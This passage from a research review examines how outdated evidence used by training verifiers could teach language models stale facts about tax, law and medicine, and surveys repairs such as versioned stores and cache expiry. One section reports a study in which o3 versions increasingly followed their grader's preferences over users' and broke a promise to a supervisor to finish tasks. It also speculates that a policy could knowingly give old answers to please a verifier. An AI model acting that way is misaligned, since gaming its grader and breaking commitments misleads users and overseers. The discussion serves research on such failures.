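In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3-mini with graders that rewarded inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance, and the resulting models gave malicious or unethical answers to some unrelated prompts. But those graders rewarded inaccuracy itself, whereas an outdated tax figure was once right and appears on official pages. In separate fine-tuning tests, mild misbehavior appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, while at 5% there was an internal warning sign but no misbehavior. A small share of outdated answers therefore seems unlikely to make a model malicious.

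### An agent that learned to search by year

The best evidence that rewards shape how a model handles dates comes from Chinese law. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained LegalSearch-R1, an agent based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B. Its training data covered 13 amendment versions of statutes from 2000 to 2025, with each answer matched to the right year.

One example is an inheritance dispute. A couple made a notarized will in 2002 and a conflicting audio-recorded will in 2004, the year they both died. Since 2021 the latest will has prevailed, but under the earlier law a recording could not override a notarized will. The agent found the 2021 change through a web search, searched a collection of statutes for "2004 notarized will", and correctly chose the notarized will.

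The agent could search the web, open pages and search that collection, which holds every version of 16 major statutes. Each article has the dates when it took effect and stopped applying. When a query mentions a year, the search excludes versions that were not in force then.

The agent made eight attempts at each question. Most tasks gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. One task asked for the text of an article as it stood on a given date, and the answer had to match almost word for word. No part of the reward scored the search queries themselves, but the training gave extra weight to steps where the agent was uncertain, to speed up learning how to plan a search.

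Over 112 training steps (two passes through the questions), the number of queries with an explicit date rose from about 100 to over 250. On the test questions, the trained agent made 502 dated queries in the seven kinds of task it had trained on and 537 in six kinds of professional exam it had not trained on. The other search agents in the comparison made between 97 and 227.

The table gives average scores out of 100. The "other six" column leaves out the task of reciting an article.

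| Model | All seven tasks | Reciting an article | Other six | New exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, without tools | 33.9 | 36.4 | 33.5 | 49.6 |
| DeepPlanner, the best rival search agent | 39.2 | 54.0 | 36.7 | 53.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without tools | 50.6 | 63.3 | 48.4 | 66.4 |
| LegalSearch-R1 | 55.9 | 96.7 | 49.1 | 63.7 |

LegalSearch-R1 did far better than the model it started from. Its lead over DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, came almost entirely from reciting articles, whose exact text it could look up. A version trained without the statute collection ended with an average training reward of 0.469, against 0.561 for the full agent. Much of the improvement therefore depended on having the right documents as well as on learning to search for them.

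Fan and colleagues attribute the gap in dated queries entirely to reinforcement learning, since all the search agents had the same base model and system prompt. That conclusion is too strong, because LegalSearch-R1 also had a search tool that filters by date, and its tool descriptions contained sample queries with years. The training questions alone can't explain the gap, since Fan and colleagues trained the rival agents on the same legal questions.

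The rise during training is better evidence, because the agent's tools and instructions stayed the same. But the rise is in the number of dated queries, not their share of all queries, so some of it could come from more searching overall. Also, 2,104 of the 3,584 training questions stated a year, so the agent often only had to copy that year into its query, which is easier than realizing that an undated question depends on a date.

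The experiment supports the general mechanism, since rewarding the final answer changed how the agent searched even though nobody rewarded dated queries directly. The scores were the training program's only information about which version of a law was right. If the reference answers had come from superseded versions, the same program would presumably have favored searches that led to those versions.

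No run in the study tested whether outdated rewards harm the model's handling of dates, or by how much. Every reward used the answer for the right year, and most came from a comparison with a fixed reference answer rather than a verifier's reading of search results. The study shows only that good rewards can improve the handling of dates.

### Could a policy learn what the verifier has wrong?

When a trained model gives an old figure, it may have lost the new one, or it may retain the new figure but give the old one because that answer scores better. A study of OpenAI's o3 suggests that the second case is possible.

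In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied four versions of o3 from successive stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and the users or developers preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences. The difference between the two copies' behavior showed whose preference each version followed.

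Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. The effect was strong in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. When the documents set users, company leaders and EU law against one another but left out the grader, the results changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks and company leaders wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when those preferences were reversed. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

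These models learned about the grader from documents, not from patterns in their rewards, and most of the tasks involved coding. The study shows that a model can act on a belief about its grader and that this tendency can grow during training, but not that a model can work out which facts a verifier gets wrong.

Whether a policy could learn its verifier's outdated errors is a matter of inference. It would need to know both the old and the new figures, give both during training, and have a simple rule that predicts which figure the verifier will accept. If developers filled a frozen evidence cache in June 2025, the rule "answer as if it were June 2025" predicts the verdict on every later change. Live search offers no such rule, because some pages are hours old and others are years out of date. A frozen cache therefore seems more likely to teach a policy its verifier's errors.

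Højmark and colleagues' method could detect this. Researchers would fine-tune two copies of the trained policy on different documents. The first copy's documents would say that the grader uses pages from June 2025 while users want current law, and the second copy's would say the reverse. If the first copy answered $15,000 and the second $15,750, the policy would still know the current figure but be answering to satisfy the grader. If both answered $15,000, the policy would probably have lost the new figure or formed a fixed habit of giving the old one. The documents would have to leave out the deduction so that they couldn't teach the policy the answer.

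### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained a model using reinforcement learning with deliberately outdated evidence and then tested it on changed facts it had not trained on. *Set the Clock* did something similar with fine-tuning, and Fan and colleagues used reinforcement learning but with the right answers.

The 317 reversals that Ahmed and colleagues collected would be suitable material. Researchers could assign half of them to training at random and hold back the rest. Adding about 3,000 questions about unchanged facts would make changed facts 5% of the training set. The starting model should sometimes give the old answer and sometimes the new one, because otherwise the rewards would have nothing to compare. Researchers could then train four groups of policies:

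| Group | Treatment of changed facts in training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Current evidence | The verifier sees pages from after each change | Shows the result of the intended training |
| Outdated evidence | The verifier sees only pages from before each change | Shows the effect of old pages |
| Random errors | The verifier sees current pages, but the researchers flip as many verdicts as the old pages got wrong, spread over all questions | Separates the effect of old pages from that of an unreliable verifier |
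| No changed facts | The researchers leave these questions out | Shows how far training alone shifts the answers |

Each group would need one version with the support rule and another with the contradiction rule, since the rules reward abstention differently. Each version would need several runs, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that two runs with the same settings can end with opposite habits. Five runs of each version would make 40 in total.

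The main measure would be the share of held-back questions that the model answers with outdated information when it can't search. If that share were higher in the outdated-evidence group than in the other three, the model would have learned a general preference for old answers. If answers got worse only on the training questions, what it learned would be limited to those facts. With about 159 held-back questions and a quarter of the answers outdated, the margin of error for one run would be about 7 percentage points, so detecting a small effect would take several runs.

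The researchers should also record abstentions, the number of figures in each answer, and how often an answer gives both versions. They could repeat the questions with dates before and after each change, and score the answer and its date together. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) reports that this stricter scoring reduced the performance of eight models by an average of 21.7% on questions from Wikipedia, because many correct answers came with a wrong date. For models that can search, the test should also record the dates in their queries and the pages they open.

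Finally, the researchers could give the outdated group current pages and continue training. If J on the changed facts then became positive, the policies should start to recover. The number of steps needed would show whether recovery takes as long as the damage did.

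## Repairs and how well they work

To reduce reward errors after a rule changes, developers can store evidence with its dates, replace old copies sooner, rank search results differently, or withhold the reward when the evidence is doubtful. Researchers have tested the first three on question-answering systems, but apparently not on a verifier that trains a policy, so the effects on training described below are partly inferences.

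### Keeping every version of a rule

A versioned store keeps each version of a rule together with its validity period. For a single filer's standard deduction, it would hold these rows:

| Tax year | Amount | Valid from | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $15,000 | October 22, 2024 | July 4, 2025 |
| 2025 | $15,750 | July 4, 2025 | No end date |
| 2026 | $16,100 | October 9, 2025 | No end date |
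| 2027 | $16,600 | November 5, 2026 | No end date |

To check a claim about tax year 2025, a program compares the as-of date with the last two columns and passes the matching row to the verifier. The first row matches April 15, 2025, and the second matches today. The program can also pass along the validity period, since the large models that Ahmed and colleagues tested handled explicit end dates almost perfectly.

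Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, built such a store for French tax law. It has 32,436 versions of articles from the tax code, its annexes and the code of tax procedure. Articles in the main code average almost six versions each, and the one on tax-exempt income has 94. Some versions are already law but take effect later, the last of them in 2031.

Their system first searches for the five most relevant articles, using an index with up to three versions of each. A program then selects the version of each article that was in force on the date in the question. This step can't rely on similarity of wording, because successive versions often differ by a single number. The standard corporate tax rate, for instance, went from 33⅓% in 2018 to 31%, 28%, 26.5% and then 25% in 2022, all in the same article.

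The team tested eleven language models on 209 questions about 33 articles. An answer counted as correct only if it had both the right article number and the exact value for the date. The table gives the average across the models.

| Evidence given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| Current text of the right article | 2.7% |
| Versions for the right date, found by the search system | 98.3% |
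| Right version of the right article, supplied directly | 99.1% |

The 2.7% is low because of how Cymbler and colleagues chose the questions. They dropped any question that one of the models had answered from memory in four attempts. They also dropped questions whose answer still appeared in the current text, so that text lacked the answer to 208 of the 209 that remained. They acknowledge that a system with only current law was bound to fail. The gap of almost 96 points therefore doesn't measure how often a verifier would need an older version. Models can, however, read off the right figure once they have the right version, since even the weakest of the eleven scored 95.2% with the search system.

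The test was also favorable because most questions (175 of 209) named the article, and the team checked that the extracts given to the models always included the answer. The German questions from Prior and colleagues were harder because they described a dispute and asked for a legal conclusion. Models with a date-filtered database got at most 87% of those conclusions right. When the researchers removed the date filter in a smaller test, accuracy dropped substantially, so the filter matters as well as the quality of the database.

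ChatGPT-5.2 declined to answer between 11 and 20 questions in each set when it used the German database, and none when it searched the web. The database had probably returned the wrong provisions. A verifier given the wrong provisions would find no support for a correct claim, and a rule that requires support would then reject the claim.

The French test presents the opposite problem to outdated guidance, because its questions concern past dates and the ordinary index holds only current law. A versioned store handles both cases if new versions arrive promptly. If the July 2025 law were missing from the deduction table, the $15,000 row would have no end date, and the program would select it without warning. Gaps in replacement records create the same weakness. Updating the French store takes one request per article, or about 8,100 requests for all six codes, so a daily update seems feasible.

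Other researchers can't fully repeat the 98.3% result because the search system is proprietary. The team did release the store, the questions and the models' answers.

### Checking numbers without a model

Cymbler and colleagues scored the answers with a program that checks for the article number and for a value within a set tolerance of the correct one. They argue against using a language model as judge because it may share the bias it is supposed to detect. A judge that has learned the 25% corporate rate might accept a fluent answer that wrongly gives 25% for 2018.

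This argument is weaker when the judge has a reference answer. Prior and colleagues used such a judge, and its scores for 192 answers correlated strongly (0.85) with a legal expert's. But a verifier in training normally has no reference answer, only the search results and its own memory, so the argument is stronger in that case.

For a single figure, a numeric check could replace the verifier's verdict. A program would compare the policy's $15,750 with the table entry for the as-of date and assign the reward. This takes little compute and anyone can audit it, but it can't determine whether a tenant's e-mail counts as a valid objection, and someone has to keep the table up to date.

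### Looking up official sources

The best source for a versioned store is the body that issues the rule. Légifrance, the French government's legal database, is a good one because it gives programs free access to every version of an article, with its start and end dates. But it can omit amounts that the law ties to inflation. Cymbler and colleagues excluded four questions about a ceiling per square meter because the tax administration publishes each year's figure separately. The US standard deduction has the same problem because the IRS publishes the adjusted amount separately.

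They list Switzerland, Belgium, Luxembourg and Germany as countries with comparable services. The German entry is doubtful because Prior and colleagues had to rely on a private website.

For US drug labels, there are three services that a program can query:

- openFDA's *Drug Labeling Overview* describes a service with the text of labels, divided into sections. It updates weekly, and most of its data starts in June 2009.
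- openFDA's *Drugs@FDA Overview* describes access to the FDA's database of approved drugs, with updates every weekday and records going back to 1939.
- DailyMed's *Application Development Support* describes a lookup on the National Library of Medicine's label site that returns the version history of a particular label.

Companies submit the label text on openFDA, and the FDA reformats it without verifying the content, so it is less authoritative than its web address suggests. According to openFDA, the text may differ from both the approved label and the label on products now on sale. After the FDA approves a revised boxed warning, the service could therefore show the old text until the company submits the new label and the weekly update runs. A verifier could use the approval database to detect a change and the label service to see what changed, withholding judgment while the two disagree.

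The verifier also has to look up the right product. It can't check a general claim about menopausal hormone therapy against a single label, because the boxed warnings differ between products.

None of these services covers US tax amounts, so a developer may have to enter them by hand. The IRS adjusted nearly 70 provisions for 2027, few enough for one person to manage. Noticing an unscheduled change, such as the July 2025 law, is harder.

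Clinical guidelines are the least suited to direct lookup because no single register contains them all and some official sites block automated access. When Ahmed and colleagues used a program to archive the official pages behind their 87 medical reversals, they captured 39. The other 48 blocked the program or were unavailable.

### Expiry dates for stored pages

Developers who can't use an official service for every claim will still store web pages. They can limit the damage from outdated pages by giving each stored copy a maximum age.

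Under the random-change model, a copy of age t still matches the live page with probability e^(−λt), where λ is the page's average number of changes per year. To keep that probability at or above a target p, the developer finds the age T at which it falls to exactly p:

e^(−λT) = p

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives −λT = ln(p), and therefore

T = −ln(p)/λ

If a page changes once a year and the target is 95%, T is 0.0513 years, or about 19 days. The table gives the maximum age for other pages and targets.

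| Target freshness | One change a month | One change a year | One change every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2 days | 38 days | 192 days |
| 95% | 1.6 days | 19 days | 94 days |
| 99% | 7 hours | 3.7 days | 18 days |

The 95% target applies to the oldest copies. Averaged over the 19 days between fetches, a copy has about a 97.5% chance of being current. For a page that changes once a year, meeting the 95% target takes about 20 fetches a year, and meeting a 99% target takes about 100.

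Choosing λ is difficult. Mansoor and colleagues estimated that half the pages about slow-changing facts change within 16 days. At that rate, the maximum age for a 95% target would fall to little more than a day. But only about a third of the edits they examined affected an answer. If that share holds for these pages, the maximum age rises to about three and a half days.

Their own system, FreshCache, uses the same exponential formula but sets a different limit on the estimated chance that each kind of stored item is out of date: 10% for a finished answer, 20% for a list of search results and 35% for the text of a page. It also uses a higher assumed rate of change for answers and lists than for page text. For slow-changing facts, these settings give maximum ages of 1.6 days for answers, 4.3 for lists and 9.9 for page text. A stored verdict, such as those *Baichuan-M3* reuses, is more like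 a finished answer than a page, so it should expire first.

In a simulation with 31,201 queries, 24 hours after the baseline crawl, FreshCache avoided 98% of searches, and 3.3% of the results it reused came from pages that had changed. A similar cache that kept each item for its full half-life avoided 99% of searches, but 23.1% of its reused results came from changed pages. The formula-based version of FreshCache also uses fixed expiry times, so its advantage over this cache comes from making them shorter.

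A second version, which estimates the risk with a small neural network, did better still, with 0.1% of answers out of date and 97% of searches avoided, but it didn't transfer well to other data. On questions based on Wikipedia, it reused stored answers for only 15.6% of queries, and 29.2% of those answers were wrong because of their age. On daily news questions, it reused almost nothing, while the formula-based version reused answers for 25.1% of queries, with 16.3% of them wrong. A developer would do better to estimate change rates from the history of the relevant official sources than to use a model fitted to other pages.

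### Refetching on known dates

Even a well-chosen expiry date works poorly for a change on a known day. If copies expire after 19 days and their fetch dates are spread evenly, about 63% of them still predate the change a week after it happens.

The remedy is a calendar of changes, including the IRS's autumn announcement, January 1 for new tax years, and the effective dates in *Federal Register* notices. Each stored page and verdict needs a fetch date and a subject label. On the day of a change, the program marks every earlier copy on that subject as expired and fetches the pages again. It should keep the old copies, labeled with an end date, to answer questions about earlier dates.

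Many owners revise their pages late or never, as with the Wikipedia pages about drugs, so the program should fetch them again several times during the first month. This won't help with pages that never change.

A calendar also misses unexpected changes, such as an update to one of NICE's living guidelines. Alerts from the issuing body can cover some of these changes, as the FDA's e-mails did for the health website NetWellness.

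### Ranking by date and replacement cues

When a search returns old and new documents together, a developer can move the newer ones up before the verifier reads them. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with an index that held one current and two outdated documents for each question. Their re-ranker takes the four documents closest in meaning to the question and gives each a score:

0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement cue

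Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. The replacement cue is 1 if the document contains explicit language about replacing earlier guidance, and 0 otherwise. The calculation takes little compute because it needs no further call to a language model.

The next table shows how many previously right answers the models lost after retrieval, with ordinary ranking and with the re-ranker.

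| Field and model | Accurate dates: ordinary | Accurate dates: re-ranked | No dates: ordinary | No dates: re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% | 75.0% | 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% | 49.4% | 50.6% |

With accurate dates, the re-ranker reduced the losses by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. But the models still lost more than half of their right answers. Without dates, the changes were small, and one increased the losses. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document, so it did worse than ordinary ranking.

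The effect may be modest partly because the formula gives little weight to small differences in age. In an index that spans 20 years, one year adds 0.025 to the score, which a difference of 0.05 in similarity can cancel. The formula also uses only the year. Form 1040-ES from January 2025 and a news article from late July 2025 would get the same recency score, although only the article could include the $15,750 deduction.

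Ahmed and colleagues set the weights in advance and didn't tune them, so another formula might work better. In an idealized test where the current document had a correct date, a simple recency rule eliminated the losses for both GPT-4o and Claude, but the researchers don't consider that a realistic estimate.

A re-ranker also needs the as-of date. For a dispute about advice given in April 2025, it should first remove later documents and then prefer the newest of the rest. The newest document may still lack authority, as with the August 2026 executive order on vaccines.

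### Withholding the reward

If the evidence remains doubtful after these steps, the training program can discard the verdict. *Baichuan-M3* instead gives the policy the same penalty for an "uncertain" label as for a refuted claim.

Withholding has to be neutral, but a reward of 0 makes an answer less likely whenever others in its group score 1. For short answers, the simplest solution is to skip the question for that training step. For long answers, the program can remove the disputed claim from the count. In the earlier example of an answer with 20 true claims, Meta's precision term would be 19/20, or 0.950, whether the answer gave $15,750, gave $15,000 or left the deduction out.

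Removing the claim from the check entirely would also let an invented figure such as $99,000 go unpenalized. If the developer knows both the old and the new amounts, the program can leave only those two unscored and still penalize any other number.

One possible trigger is a conflict between sources. Ahmed and colleagues' re-ranker already flags documents that match the question almost equally well but have conflicting dates, though they didn't test the flag for this purpose. A conflict trigger would have limited benefit. When old and new pages appear together, strict verifiers already fail both figures, so the only benefit of withholding would be to stop the policy from learning to avoid figures. The trigger would also miss cases where every page is old, because the sources agree on the outdated answer.

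That case needs a second trigger based on the calendar of changes. The program withholds the reward if the rule has changed and all the evidence predates the change. In the earlier illustration, 75 of every 100 changed questions trained the outdated answer and 15 trained the current one. If the developer withheld rewards for 80% of changed questions, without knowing which answer each would train, the number training the outdated answer would fall to 15, but the number training the current one would also fall, to 3.

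Withholding leaves the policy with no training on the newest rules, so it keeps its earlier preference, which is often for the older figure. This matters less for a policy that can search when it answers.

The downside of a hold also depends on how long it lasts. If a developer had waited for the IRS to publish the new 2025 deduction, the hold would have lasted 97 days, longer than some training runs. A hold on the childhood vaccine schedule could last indefinitely if it waits for the ongoing court case to end. A better rule is to end the hold as soon as someone has confirmed the new text in an official source, and then to score answers against that text instead of the search results. Under this rule, the statute would have been enough to end the deduction hold on July 4.

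A sensitive conflict trigger could also discard much of the training set, since more than half the questions in Selvam and Ghosh's deliberately hard test had conflicting search results.

No published experiment seems to have measured how withholding affects outdated answers. The closest evidence comes from Zhao, Ding and colleagues, whose search agents regained most of their lost accuracy when the researchers removed training questions that couldn't be answered from the incomplete Wikipedia. This suggests dropping questions with bad evidence can be better than training on them.

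### Monitoring with recent changes

A developer also needs to know whether the repairs are working. The usual way to monitor an automated judge is to give it the same labeled items repeatedly. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a careful version of this method for companies that use a language model to score their products. When the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has changed.

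Li's method sets aside 200 items with human scores and has the judge rescore one of them after every five new items. A running total grows when the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores moves consistently away from its starting value. The method raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, which is set so that the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

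In one test, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. It raised false alarms in about 3% of runs without a change, compared with 75% and 67% for a common method that repeats an ordinary significance test after every observation. Monitoring cost about 64% as much as having the stronger judge score everything, and the repeated items accounted for 20 of those 64 percentage points.

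The method can identify the judge as the cause because the items and their human scores never change. For the same reason, it can't detect that the facts have changed. Suppose a fixed set compiled in March 2025 includes the claim that the 2025 deduction is $15,000, labeled true. After July 4, a verifier with old pages still accepts the claim, which matches the label, so the method detects no problem. A verifier that has found the new law rejects the claim, and the method counts this as evidence that the verifier has drifted. Li recognizes that labels can go out of date and recommends refreshing them periodically.

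A developer therefore needs a fixed set containing only settled facts, such as the deduction for tax year 2020, and a second set of recent changes, with new ones added regularly.

| Event | Fixed set of settled facts | Renewed set of recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier's model or instructions change | Agreement with the labels may shift | Results may shift |
| A rule changes and the verifier finds only old pages | No shift | Current answers fail and outdated ones pass |
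| A rule changes and the verifier finds the new text | No shift | Current answers pass and outdated ones fail |

Each item in the renewed set needs the old answer, the new answer and the date of the change. The developer submits both answers as claims, using the same search engine, cache and instructions as in training. The two acceptance rates give J for changed claims, which overall accuracy does not show. Repeating the claims with an as-of date before the change shows whether the verifier is just choosing the newest figure.

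The set doesn't have to be large. At the illustrative acceptance rates of 25% and 85%, 100 changes would give a J of −0.60 with a margin of error of about 0.11, which is enough to show that the verifier is reinforcing the wrong answers. If J is close to zero, a margin of 0.10 would require about 200 changes.

Programs can find many of the candidates. Cymbler and colleagues released a script that compares successive versions of an article and lists the values that changed, with their dates. People then have to check the questions, which takes the most work. When Prior and colleagues had a language model draft questions about German amendments, legal experts accepted only 312 of 697. Some of the rejected questions concerned purely editorial amendments or had the same outcome under both versions, and others had legal errors in the answer. At that rate, 100 usable questions would take about 220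 drafts. Of the accepted questions, 39 duplicated another question about the same amendment, so the 312 questions covered fewer than 312 separate changes.

Adding new items makes results from different months harder to compare. Ahmed and colleagues plan to handle this by keeping each release of their collection unchanged and recording later reversals in a new release, with a log of the differences. A developer could do the same and retest older items to see how many weeks pass before the verifier accepts a new rule.

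The renewed monitoring set should stay out of training, because a policy or verifier tuned on the changes it covers would score better on them than on others. It should also use a different record of changes from the verifier's. If both rely on a database that has missed an amendment, the verifier will apply the old rule and the monitoring set will have no question about the amendment.
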